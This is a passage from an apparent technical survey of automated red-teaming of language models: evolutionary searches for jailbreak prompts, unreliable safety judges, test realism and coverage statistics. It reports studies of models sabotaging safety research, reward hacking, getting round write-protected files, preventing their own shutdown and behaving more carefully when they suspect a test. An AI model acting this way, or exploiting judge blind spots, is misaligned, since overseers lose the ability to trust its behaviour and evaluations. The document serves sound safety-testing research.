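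It is also unclear how varied the 10,418 prompts are. Dang and colleagues found that the one-per-cell sets were about as diverse as Rainbow Teaming's, but they didn't measure the full archive because the calculation would have taken too long. As they describe it, the similarity filter works on each new batch of prompts, so a cell could still accumulate near-copies from different batches. A tester could check by removing near-duplicates from a few cells and counting what is left.

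### Searching over named strategies

Another approach is to change a description of the prompt instead of its text. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) represents each candidate as a combination of labels: one of six strategies (such as role play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical setting), an optional second strategy, a persona, and one of six ways to encode the text, including none. A program assembles the prompt from templates, so the prompt uses the strategy and encoding in its labels, and a tester can see from the labels what worked.

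The archive had 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six bands of prompt length. With 30 candidates in each of 30 generations, the search filled 36 cells, or 17 percent, and stopped filling new ones after about 20 generations. Many of the empty cells may be impossible to fill, because a prompt's length depends largely on its template and encoding. If so, the low coverage is only weak evidence that the search missed prompts it could have found.

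Mitra found different weaknesses in different models. GPT-4o-mini did worst on encoded text with a hypothetical or multi-turn framing, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worst on encoded text with a direct or multi-turn request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.4 (an ambiguous answer) with every strategy, so the search had no better prompts to build on, much as when a model refuses everything.

This is weak evidence about the models themselves. The judge only looked for common refusal phrases, and a manual check of 50 answers suggested it was wrong about 12 percent of the time. Every prompt asked for an unspecified harmful thing, so even a compliant answer might contain nothing dangerous. The "multi-turn" prompts were single messages. The best scores for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini are 0.8, although the method allows only 0, 0.4 and 1.

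### Species instead of cells

RainbowPlus and Mitra's method need someone to design a grid. Shelar and Desell avoid this by grouping prompts into *species* as the search finds them. The search sometimes selects two parents from the same species and sometimes one parent from each of three species. It stops using a species that has not improved for some time.

Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared two ways to measure similarity. One used the distance between embeddings. The other used a model of entailment, which estimates whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two ways to form species:

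- *Leader-based grouping* adds a new prompt to a species if it is close enough to that species' highest-scoring member. Otherwise the prompt waits until a similar one arrives.
- *Density-based grouping* links neighbouring prompts and treats connected ones as a species. If P is close to Q and Q is close to R, all three can belong together even when P and R have little in common.

Each combination ran ten times, with 2,000 tests per run, against Llama 3.1 8B. An OpenAI moderation model provided the scores, from 0 to 1. The experiments also included a search without species.

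| Similarity | Grouping | Species at the end (median) | Average score of the 50 best prompts (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Density | 55 | 0.80 |
| Entailment | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Entailment | Density | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | None | – | 0.60 |

Density-based grouping looks better than leader-based grouping, but ten runs were too few to be sure. The 95 percent interval for its advantage ran from −0.11 to 0.22 with embeddings and from −0.004 to 0.32 with entailment.

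The results show more clearly that the number of species is a poor guide to success or variety. The best 50 prompts became more alike over time in every version, and no way of forming species slowed this consistently. Entailment with density-based grouping put nearly all the grouped prompts into one species, yet it tied for the highest score. Of its 70 ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, 34 came from a single starting prompt, and Shelar and Desell found paraphrases when they inspected one run. With embeddings and density-based grouping, by contrast, the 21 species in the same score range covered 20 topics.

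The choice of similarity measure probably caused much of this difference. In a preliminary test on 3,139 prompts, density-based grouping placed 1.7 percent of the grouped prompts with the wrong topic when it used embeddings, and 80.6 percent when it used entailment. With species, a tester doesn't need to list categories but still has to check that the groups make sense.

### Rewarding novelty

A grid or a set of species limits which prompts compete with each other. A novelty reward instead changes the search's objective, so that it also scores each prompt by how far it or its response is from earlier ones. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in 2011, replaces or supplements the usual score with distance from behaviour found earlier. Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds novelty rewards when training a test-prompt generator.

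Wang and colleagues give two measures that such methods use, one based on word overlap and one on embeddings. With φ(*x*) as the embedding of a prompt *x*, the second is

novelty(*x*) = −Σ cos(φ(*x*), φ(*x′*)), summed over all earlier prompts *x′*.

The cosine is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones, so a prompt loses less if it resembles few earlier prompts. In a simple version, the total reward is the judge's score plus a weight times the novelty. Suppose there are two earlier prompts, both about Sydney, and three candidates:

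| Candidate | Judge's score | Similarity to each earlier prompt | Novelty | Reward, weight 0.5 | Reward, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase about Sydney | 1 | 0.9 | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| False claim about history | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Request for a soup recipe | 0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The history prompt comes first with either weight, but with a weight of 1 the harmless soup request outranks a paraphrase that causes a failure. The sum of similarities also grows with the number of earlier prompts, so with 100 earlier prompts at the same similarities, the soup request would come first even with a weight of 0.5. Averaging the similarities instead of adding them prevents this.

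Novelty rewards need no list of categories, so they can lead a search to subjects that nobody planned to test. But they don't reserve a place for each kind of prompt. Once a search has found many prompts about false capitals, new ones get little reward even if they expose a much worse failure. In a grid, a prompt that exposed a worse failure would still replace the one stored in its cell.

Rewarding novelty can also reduce the number of failures found, as it did in Sorokin and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues say that earlier attempts to get more varied prompts from trained generators lowered the generators' success rates.

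### Common problems with archives

#### Missing cells

A grid preserves only the differences that its descriptors record. Suppose a prompt makes the model invent a source by mentioning a deadline. If no descriptor records deadlines, that prompt competes with every other prompt about invented sources, and the search may soon replace it. RainbowPlus would keep the prompt if it scored above the threshold, but wouldn't look for more like it.

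*Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive whose cells change during the search. The tester sets only the number of cells. Each cell has a centre, a point that represents one kind of behaviour. When the archive is full, the program measures the distance from a new result to its nearest centre. If this distance is greater than the distance between the two closest centres, the program starts a new cell for the result and removes one of the two cells with those centres. Otherwise, the new result competes with the result already in its nearest cell.

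The experiments used three games, including Pong, and the main ones compared ways to choose opponents, so they don't show whether such an archive would find language-model failures that a fixed grid misses. A tester would also first have to turn prompts or answers into points, probably with an embedding model, and the archive would miss any difference that the embeddings don't capture.

#### Wrong labels

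Rainbow Teaming assumes that the generator has followed its instructions. Suppose the generator is told to write a tentative geography prompt but writes a confident one, and the model agrees with the false claim. The prompt goes into the tentative cell with a score of 1. The archive then shows a failure that no tentative prompt caused, and a tentative prompt that scores 0.6 can't replace it.

Some evidence suggests that Rainbow Teaming's risk labels were mostly right. When Llama Guard counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the risk category of the prompt's cell, the success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B was still 95 percent. This check doesn't test whether the attack-style labels were right.

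Wang and colleagues label each prompt after the test. One model assigns the risk category from the prompt and answer, and another assigns the style from the prompt alone. They also train the generator with a reward that depends on the labels:

reward = P(requested category) · P(requested style) · unsafe score,

averaged over the target model's possible answers. If an answer has an unsafe score of 0.9 but the probabilities are 0.8 for the category and 0.5 for the style, the reward is only 0.36.

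Wang and colleagues' method, QDRT, trains several generators and gives each a share of the styles. They report 27.63 percent better coverage and a 25.97 percent higher sum of scores than existing training methods. These figures cover the whole method, so they don't show how much the labels helped. The comparison also favours QDRT, because it uses the same kind of grid that QDRT rewards its generators for filling. Labelling afterwards is still a sensible precaution, but the labelling model makes mistakes too, so people should check a sample from each cell.

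#### New wording for the same test

A search can fill an archive with prompts that are worded differently but repeat the same few ideas. Wang and colleagues argue that novelty measures in general have this problem, because a large distance in wording or embeddings doesn't guarantee a different kind of attack.

Rainbow Teaming's filter has a similar limitation because it compares wording. The filter cut average word overlap almost in half, but similarity, as measured by a language model's representations, fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The filter also compares a new prompt only with its parent, so two prompts from different parents can be almost identical.

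Descriptors based on content help, as long as the labels are right. As a further check, Shelar and Desell suggest reporting the topics of the best prompts along with their scores and diversity. In their experiment, this showed that two versions with the same median score differed greatly in their coverage of the starting topics.

#### Dependence on one target model

An archive records what worked against the model the search was testing. Samvelyan and colleagues ran each archive on other models to measure how well its prompts transferred. The table shows the percentage of prompts that drew at least one unsafe answer in four tries, according to Llama Guard.

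| Archive built against | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 3-Instruct 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 95 | 57 | 64 | 67 | 48 |
| Llama 3-Instruct 8B | 36 | 90 | 82 | 75 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 10 | 96 | 65 | 12 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3 | 16 | 93 | 93 | 41 |

On average, archives worked about half as well on other models as on the model they were built against. Those built against the safer Llama models generally transferred better. Llama 2 failed on only 1 percent of the prompts in Mistral's archive, so a tester using that archive alone would have thought it almost completely safe. It failed on 95 percent of the prompts in an archive built against Llama 2 itself.

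A tester can save effort by starting a search on a new model from an old archive, without treating the old results as a measure of the new model's safety. Building one archive against several models at once might also help, but the transfer experiments didn't test this.

Anne and colleagues let both sides adapt. Their algorithm finds varied strategies for one side of a game, uses a selection of them as fixed opponents for the other side, and then swaps the sides. Choosing opponents by tournament results gave better and more varied strategies than the original method, which chose them by their behaviour. The equivalent for language models would be to train the target on an archive, search again, and repeat. Samvelyan and colleagues expect several such rounds to make a model safer, but they ran only one.

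## Checking that a retained prompt shows a real failure

Archives and guided searches both depend on a judge to identify which prompts caused a failure. Judges make mistakes, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring prompts also keeps many that the judge wrongly marked as failures.

### How search magnifies judge errors

Suppose a search tries 1,000 candidate prompts, and 10 of them cause a real failure. The judge catches 90 percent of real failures and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other answers.

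| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Other answers (990) | 20 | 970 |

The search keeps 29 prompts, but only 9 (31 percent) show a real failure. The judge was right about 98 percent of the answers, but nearly all of its correct verdicts were passes, which the search discards. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts had caused real failures, the same judge would have correctly flagged 450 answers and wrongly flagged only 10. A single flag is therefore weaker evidence when the target model rarely fails.

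In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. A language-model judge flagged some of the transcripts, but when people reviewed a subset of these, every one was a false alarm. It may be that none of the flagged transcripts showed a real failure.

Feedback can increase the proportion of false failures in later rounds. Suppose each of the 29 prompts gets ten variants. A judge's mistake, such as flagging a harmless answer because it contains alarming words, might recur in half of a prompt's variants, while a real failure recurs in a quarter. The next round would then add about 100 false failures and at most 23 real ones.

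*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents a similar effect in jailbreak research. The Best-of-N attack it examines draws up to 10,000 answers to slightly altered versions of one request, and researchers usually count a success if the judge flags any of them. With 10,000 answers, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 would produce about ten false flags per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. It came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rated harmful.

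In the example above, the same correction gives 29 × 0.31 = 9, which is the right number of failures, but it doesn't identify which nine prompts show real failures. The tester also needs human labels for the same target model and kind of prompt, because precision varies with both.

### Adding a second judge

A second judge could check the 29 flagged answers. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's, it will confirm about 8 of the 9 real failures and, on average, 0.4 of the 20 false alarms. About 95 percent of the remaining prompts will then show real failures, but the second check will also discard about one real failure.

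But if the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, about 10 false failures remain and the share of real failures is only 45 percent. Two judges built on similar models could easily have this many mistakes in common, because they may have learned from the same text and labelled examples and may react to the same superficial features of an answer.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes close to testing this arrangement. One automatic judge screened the answers from several attacks, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. The researchers then ran four other safety judges on a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench judge was right about 45 percent of the time on plain requests to Llama-3.1-8B and 58 percent of the time on plain requests to a larger Gemma model.

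The paper's conclusion that safety judges do little better than a coin flip in adversarial testing is too broad, because another judge had already flagged every answer in the test. The four judges would probably do much better on ordinary output, which includes many obvious refusals. But the result applies directly to a tester who wants a second opinion on flagged answers, and it is discouraging.

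The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. For three of them, accuracy fell from 51–59 percent to 17–30 percent on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Some of this drop may come from human labelling errors, since a label that every judge disagrees with is more likely than most to be wrong. Even so, unanimous agreement is weak evidence that a verdict is correct, because on several kinds of request the judges agreed almost completely and were consistently wrong.

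A different kind of check is more likely to be independent of the first judge. For an agent, a program can often determine from the trace whether an email was sent or a file changed. For other failures, a person can read 29 answers in an afternoon. Neither check finds real failures that the first judge missed, so the person should also read a sample of the unflagged answers.

### How closely judges match people

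Judges do better on some tasks than on others. Gupta and colleagues compared the scores from Bloom's judge with their own labels for 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.1 agreed most with the human labellers on transcripts with very low or very high scores. Both models had an advantage because the team had revised the judge's instructions in response to mistakes these models made.

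A rank correlation measures whether the judge ranks transcripts in the same order as people do, not whether they agree on which ones are failures. Bloom counts a score of 7 or more as a failure, so a judge that scored everything two points too high would make every transcript that deserved a 5 or 6 count as a failure, while keeping an almost perfect correlation. Forty transcripts are also too few to measure a small false-positive rate. Even if all 40 were harmless, a judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless transcripts would have a 45 percent chance of flagging none.

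Gupta and colleagues also had judges score the same transcripts five times. Claude models almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied much more. Consistent scores make feedback less noisy, but they can still be wrong.

Mutating a prompt's style can also make the judge less reliable, because the style of the answer often changes too. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports and stories. Human labels hardly changed, but HarmBench's judge missed 36 percent of the harmful answers when they were written as stories, up from 12 percent. The share missed rose from 50 to 70 percent for the judge ShieldGemma and from 2 to 12 percent for WildGuard. Llama Guard missed slightly fewer harmful answers but wrongly flagged more harmless ones.

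With 50 harmful answers, WildGuard's increase amounts to five more misses, so the exact figures are uncertain. In another test, WildGuard was the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, but it classified every harmful answer as safe when Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each one.

A search that compares role play with plain questions may therefore be comparing the judge's accuracy on each style. A tester can check this by labelling a few dozen answers in each style before the search starts and measuring the judge's errors for each style.

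### Three checks on a retained prompt

It makes sense to start with the quickest check. Reading a prompt takes seconds and reading the answer takes a little longer, while finding out whether a failure recurs requires generating dozens of new answers.

#### Does the prompt still test the intended behaviour?

A reviewer should first read the prompt without the model's answer and write down what it tests. If a rewrite has removed the user's pressure from the prompt about Sydney, a wrong answer is still a failure, but it is no longer an example of sycophancy.

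Some passing tests need the same check. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents with Petri in *Audit tools of the trade*. In one sycophancy test, Petri's auditor model wrote its tool commands as ordinary text, so no conversation took place. The run still received the lowest possible score, which normally means good behaviour.

The auditor's background information can also change what a seed tests. Slater and colleagues gave auditors transcripts of the target model on a benchmark for reward hacking, which here means using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average reward-hacking score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10. Giving the auditors only the abstract of the benchmark's paper produced most of the increase. A tester who compares two rounds of a search should therefore keep the auditor's instructions and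 resources the same.

#### Is the response a failure under a written rule?

The rule for what counts as a failure has to be set before anyone reads the answers, because borderline cases are easy to argue either way afterwards. For a prompt that claims Sydney is the capital of Australia, the rule might be that an answer fails if it accepts the claim without correcting it. An answer that calls the mistake understandable and then names Canberra would pass.

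The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model partly complied, even if it added warnings or its instructions wouldn't work. This rule is reasonable for measuring willingness to help. A tester who wants to measure practical danger would need a stricter rule, which would give a lower failure rate on the same answers.

Narrow rules are easier to apply. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tests whether coding agents exceed their instructions. In one scenario, the agent needs to edit a write-protected file. The judge decides only whether the agent tried to get round the protection, and it marks close decisions as tough calls, which a person with limited time can read first.

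#### Does the failure recur?

A prompt that fails 5 percent of the time can easily pass a repeat test:

| New runs | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

The figures in the table are 0.95ⁿ for *n* runs. The run that first exposed the failure shouldn't count towards the estimated rate, because the search kept the prompt due to that failure. A prompt that fails in its first run and in none of the next ten has an estimated rate of zero in ten, not one in eleven. The table shows that zero in ten is still quite compatible with a rate of 5 percent.

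Repeat runs also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge has a false-positive rate of 2 percent, 50 runs of a prompt that never fails will produce one flag on average, while 50 runs of a prompt that fails 5 percent of the time will produce about three. These counts are too close to separate the two prompts reliably, so someone has to read the flagged answers. A judge may also misread the same kind of answer every time, making a false failure seem to recur, which is another reason to apply the written rule first.

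Running each of the 29 prompts 50 times would take two hours at five seconds per answer. If the first two checks have removed the false failures, the remaining nine prompts take less than 40 minutes.

Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 Bloom scenarios five times. Scenarios with a high or low average score gave similar results each time, while those in the middle varied a lot. But a failure that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 77 percent chance of not appearing in five runs, so some scenarios that looked reliably safe may not have been.

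### Coverage that appears by chance

Randomness in a model's answers affects coverage as well as failures. Suppose a model gives a heavily hedged answer to 2 percent of prompts, whatever their wording. The first prompt to get such an answer reaches a new response category, so the search keeps that prompt and uses queries on its variants, even though they are no more likely than any other prompt to get a hedged answer.

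To avoid this, the search can run a candidate five more times and keep it only if the new category appears at least twice in those runs. A category that the prompt produces 2 percent of the time passes about once in 260 attempts, while one that it produces half the time passes 81 percent of the time. This adds few runs overall because the search repeats a prompt only when it seems to have reached a new category.

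Coverage totals are also unstable. Suppose there are 30 rare kinds of response, each with a 1 percent chance of appearing in any answer. Fifty prompts, run once each, would produce about 12 of them. Running the same prompts again would raise the combined total to about 19, though the test set is no better. Two seed sets can therefore be compared fairly only if both produce the same number of answers. Repeating the whole comparison shows how much the totals vary by chance.

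### Realism and evaluation awareness

A prompt that passes all these checks can still misrepresent how the model normally behaves if it looks like a test. Repeated mutation can add implausible details, such as a password left in an unusually convenient place. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave more carefully than it would with a real user.

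Evaluation awareness casts more doubt on passes than on failures. A failure on an artificial prompt still happened, although ordinary users may never write anything similar. Realism matters less for jailbreaks, since attackers can write strange prompts.

#### Counting remarks about testing

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions, in its answer or reasoning, that it might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent of cases with reasoning turned on, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 percent. These rates are lower bounds on how often the models suspected a test, because a model can suspect one without mentioning it.

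For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to reduce such remarks. A classifier checked each of the auditor's actions and requested a new version of any that seemed implausible, and the team rewrote the seeds to add concrete detail and remove suspicious cues. On Claude models, the median reduction in evaluation awareness was 37.2 percent with the classifier, 21.7 percent with the new seeds, and 47.3 percent with both. These are relative reductions, so with both changes, a model that had mentioned testing in 30 percent of runs would still do so in about 16 percent.

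Anthropic developed the changes by looking at spoken suspicion and had no concrete evidence of how much they reduced unspoken suspicion. Editing can remove fake-looking tool results, but a test of whether an agent abuses its authority has to give it authority, which may itself seem suspicious.

#### Comparing tests with real conversations

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measure realism without relying on the model's remarks. They show a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which is the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the real transcript for the test. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would give a rate of about 50 percent.

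On coding tests for reward hacking, giving the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code raised the realism rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, while the target model, Sonnet 4.5, cheated about as often as before. In a more dramatic scenario, where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the realism rate stayed near zero until the team rewrote the seed. It then reached only 19.3 percent with the real materials. Real conversations about harmful subjects also looked more like tests to the judge than ordinary coding sessions did, so even a perfect imitation of a harmful request might score below 50 percent.

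Asking a judge to rate realism directly works less well. Kissane and colleagues found that such ratings clustered around a few values and that the judge sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests. In Slater and colleagues' experiments, three judges agreed moderately well about behaviour but hardly at all about realism, probably because most realism scores fell in a narrow range.

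Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, use more computation for each of the auditor's actions. The auditor writes four candidates, and a copy of the target model criticises each over two rounds, then picks the one that looks most like real use.

| Target model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate with refinement |
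|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Each target also judged its own tests, so the rows don't show which model received the most realistic ones. Dish, the add-on that runs the target inside its real coding software, raised Sonnet 4.6's rate from 9 to 21 percent on a separate set of coding tests. It had much smaller effects on the other models and didn't reduce remarks about testing.

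The refined conversations tended to drift from their seeds. For GPT-5.5, the score for how well they kept to the seed's purpose fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. A tester who edits a prompt for realism therefore needs to check that it still tests the intended behaviour.

Refinement also changed which failures appeared and how often. Concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had usually refused when the harm was explicit, but it often went along with harm hidden in routine work. It may have been more cautious when a test was obvious, but the requests in the refined tests were also subtler, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

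By contrast, Slater and colleagues found that reward-hacking scores fell when they gave the auditor a real codebase, from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another, even though judges rated the tests with the codebase as more realistic in both pairings. The codebase may have restricted the kinds of scenario the auditor could invent. More realistic tests don't reliably produce more failures or fewer.

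#### Continuing a real session

To avoid inventing most of the conversation, Lim and Neo cut a real coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, steering it towards the situation they want to test. In comparisons with other real sessions, 90 of these tests had a realism win rate of 42 percent, against 43 percent for the original sessions and 29 percent for tests that Petri built from scratch. The target model voiced possible suspicion in five of the 900 continued sessions and never stated outright that it was in a test.

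The 90 tests came from only ten original sessions. The realism judge also read the real opening together with the invented ending, so a long opening could hide an unconvincing ending. Showing the judge only the last few exchanges of both transcripts would be a harder test.

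## What coverage says about failures not yet found

A retained prompt that survives every check is evidence only about a failure the search found. Testers often also treat high coverage as a sign that few failures remain. Whether that is reasonable depends on how closely coverage tracks failures. Researchers have studied this relationship for much longer in ordinary software than in language models.

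### Coverage and failures found

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and find more failures, so coverage and failures can look related even when they aren't. Suppose prompts fall at random into 100 topics, and every prompt has a 2 percent chance of exposing a failure, whatever its topic. On average, 50 prompts reach about 40 topics and expose one failure, while 200 prompts reach about 87 topics and expose four. Failures rise with coverage, but choosing 50 prompts to cover more topics would still expose only one failure on average.

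Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) controlled for suite size in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They generated 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and counted how many artificial faults each suite detected. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and fault detection was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of code coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. They recommend using coverage to find undertested code but not as a quality target.

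Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Fuzzers that covered more code also found more bugs, and the correlation was very strong. But the fuzzer that covered the most code often wasn't the one that found the most bugs. Suppose fuzzer A covers 10,200 branches and finds 9 bugs, B covers 10,000 and finds 11, and C covers 4,000 and finds 2. Coverage and bugs found are highly correlated across the three, but B finds more bugs than A with slightly less coverage.

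Prompt testers can probably expect something similar. A test set that covers 20 percent of a sensible topic grid has serious gaps, but one that covers 85 percent is not clearly better at finding failures than one that covers 80 percent. The direct evidence for language models is thin and mixed, with a near-zero result for neuron coverage and uneven results for RACC.

#### Testing a coverage measure for prompts

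A coverage measure should be judged by how well it predicts failures among test sets that produce the same number of answers. The comparison should include randomly chosen sets and sets chosen with ordinary text embeddings. If the measure does no better than these, it isn't worth the extra work.

The failures in the comparison must also not have influenced the choice of coverage units. If a tester discovers that deadlines make the model invent sources and then adds "deadline" to the categories, the measure will favour sets that expose that failure. To avoid this, the tester can settle the categories first and use failures that users or another team find later. If the measure is useful, sets with higher coverage should expose more of those failures.

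Nobody knows how many natural failures a model has, so researchers can instead test a coverage measure on a known number of deliberately planted faults. One team trains copies of a model to misbehave in, say, 20 particular situations, and checks that the original model doesn't misbehave in them. A second team, which doesn't know the situations, builds sets of 200 prompts, choosing some sets for high coverage and others at random. If the high-coverage sets expose an average of 12 planted faults and the random sets expose 8, the measure has helped find faults.

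The artificial faults that Inozemtseva and Holmes used were small changes to a program's code. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a comparable harmless fault for a language model. In its password game, the model must never reveal a password contained in its instructions, so the experimenter knows exactly what counts as a failure and can measure how close each prompt comes to causing one.

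Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, especially if a single keyword triggers each of them. A convincing set would include some faults that appear in only a few percent of answers and some that are triggered only by two or three features together. It would also help if different people planted the faults and designed the coverage units, because otherwise the same ideas about what can go wrong would shape both.

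### What an archive can certify

A developer who has found and repaired failures in 90 percent of an archive's cells can't conclude from this that the worst remaining failure is mild, as *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) proves.

Their target is not a chatbot but a process reward model, which scores each step of a worked solution. Their search takes a correct solution to a mathematics problem and edits it so that the answer becomes wrong but the score goes up. They call such an edit an exploit, and its severity is the increase in score. They search with MAP-Elites, using severity as the score, and distinguish three kinds of coverage:

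- *Visitation coverage* is the share of cells in which the search tested at least one edit.
- *Exploit coverage* is the share in which it found an exploit, which makes it a form of failure coverage.
- *Robustness coverage* is the share in which, after repair, somebody has established an upper limit on severity.

Robustness coverage is the kind of coverage that would support a safety claim, but a search alone can't establish it. A cell where the search finds no failures may still contain some.

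Even full knowledge of the repaired cells limits only the average severity across all cells, not the worst. Suppose severity runs from 0 to 1 and a developer has proved that it is at most 0.05 in 90 of 100 cells. The average is then at most 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145, but severity could still be as high as 1 in any of the other ten cells.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew. Whenever the search reached a cell, the simulation reduced that cell's severity to 0.02.

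| Cells reached | Worst severity left |
|---|---|
| 29% | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Raising coverage from 55 to 82 percent did not improve the worst case. Unlike the simulated training, real training may repair a cell only partly or make another cell worse.

A limit on the worst case requires some assumption about how quickly severity can change between similar attacks. Suppose severity can change by at most *L* for each unit of distance, every possible attack lies within a distance *r* of one that the tester has checked, and all the checked attacks have a severity of at most ε. Then

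worst severity ≤ ε + *L* · *r*.

Shihab and Afrin put rough numbers from a real reward model into this formula, with ε = 0.02 and *L* = 0.46. Checking either the five or the 20 most severe of the 25 cells gave 0.48, because at least one kind of edit was still missing and *r* was still 1. Checking all 25 reduced the figure to 0.02. They do not call this a guarantee, because 0.46 is the steepest change they observed, not necessarily the steepest possible, and distances between cells ignore differences between attacks in the same cell. The assumption looks even harder to defend for chat prompts, where one added word, such as "deadline", might change an answer completely. *L* would then be too large for the formula to be useful.

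#### The five-by-five grid

The grid in the real experiments had 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five amounts of editing. The search found exploits in ten of these cells, 44 in total, so exploit coverage was 40 percent. This figure describes only the grid and not all the ways to fool the reward model, because two edits in the same cell could differ greatly in meaning and the grid left out every other kind of edit.

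A clever search was also unnecessary because there were so few cells. Each method could test 45 edits per problem, enough to try every cell. Trying them all found exploits in 48 percent of the cells.

Repairing the reward model reduced how often the search found exploits more than it reduced the severity of the worst one. The search found an exploit on 14.8 percent of the test problems before training and on 3.7 to 7.4 percent afterwards. The worst remaining exploit was still half to two-thirds as severe as the worst one before training. Training on randomly chosen attacks worked at least as well as training on the archive, and all 20 exploits found for the repair used one kind of edit, adding plausible but empty checking steps. The archive's main advantage was its organised record of what the search had and hadn't found.

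### Estimating the chance of something new

A coverage figure describes the tests already run. To estimate what the next test might show, *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) borrows a method that ecologists use to estimate, from a limited catch of insects, how many species they have missed. In this model, a test corresponds to a captured insect, and a coverage unit, such as a branch, corresponds to a species.

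The basic estimate comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, whose work on naval Enigma ciphers during the Second World War The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses as its example. With *n* tests and *f*₁ units seen exactly once,

chance that the next test shows something new ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

If each test reaches one unit, a test taken out of the set is new compared with the rest only when no other test reached the same unit. The formula therefore gives the share of tests that would have been new if they had come last.

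Suppose a tester runs 2,000 prompts and sorts the answers into categories by subject and type of response. If 12 categories contain exactly one answer, the chance that the next prompt produces an answer in a new category is about 12/2,000, or 0.6 percent. Repeating the experiment could easily give 8 or 16 such categories, so the true chance might be somewhat lower or higher.

Now suppose that none of the 2,000 answers was a failure. If the tests were independent, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is the rate at which a run of 2,000 passes would have only a 5 percent chance:

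1 − 0.05^(1/2,000) ≈ 0.15 percent.

The upper limit on how often the model fails is roughly three divided by the number of tests, which here is 0.15 percent. This doesn't conflict with the 0.6 percent, which is an estimate of how often the next prompt will show any new behaviour, most of which may be harmless.

In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) points out that if no test has failed, the first failure will be something new. A failure therefore can't be more likely than something new, so the estimated chance of something new is also a rough ceiling on the failure rate. With 12 units seen once, this ceiling is looser than the 0.15 percent limit. With one such unit, it would be 0.05 percent, but one unit is far too few to rely on.

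#### What more testing would add

The same counts can help a tester decide whether to continue. Let *f*₂ be the number of units seen exactly twice. The usual estimate of how many units the tests have missed is

*f*₀ ≈ *f*₁² / (2*f*₂).

If eight units appear twice, this gives 12² / 16 = 9 missing units. Böhme's formula for future discoveries then predicts that another 2,000 prompts would find between six and seven of them and reduce the chance that the next prompt finds a new one from 0.6 to about 0.16 percent. If each test costs only a few cents, running them may be worthwhile.

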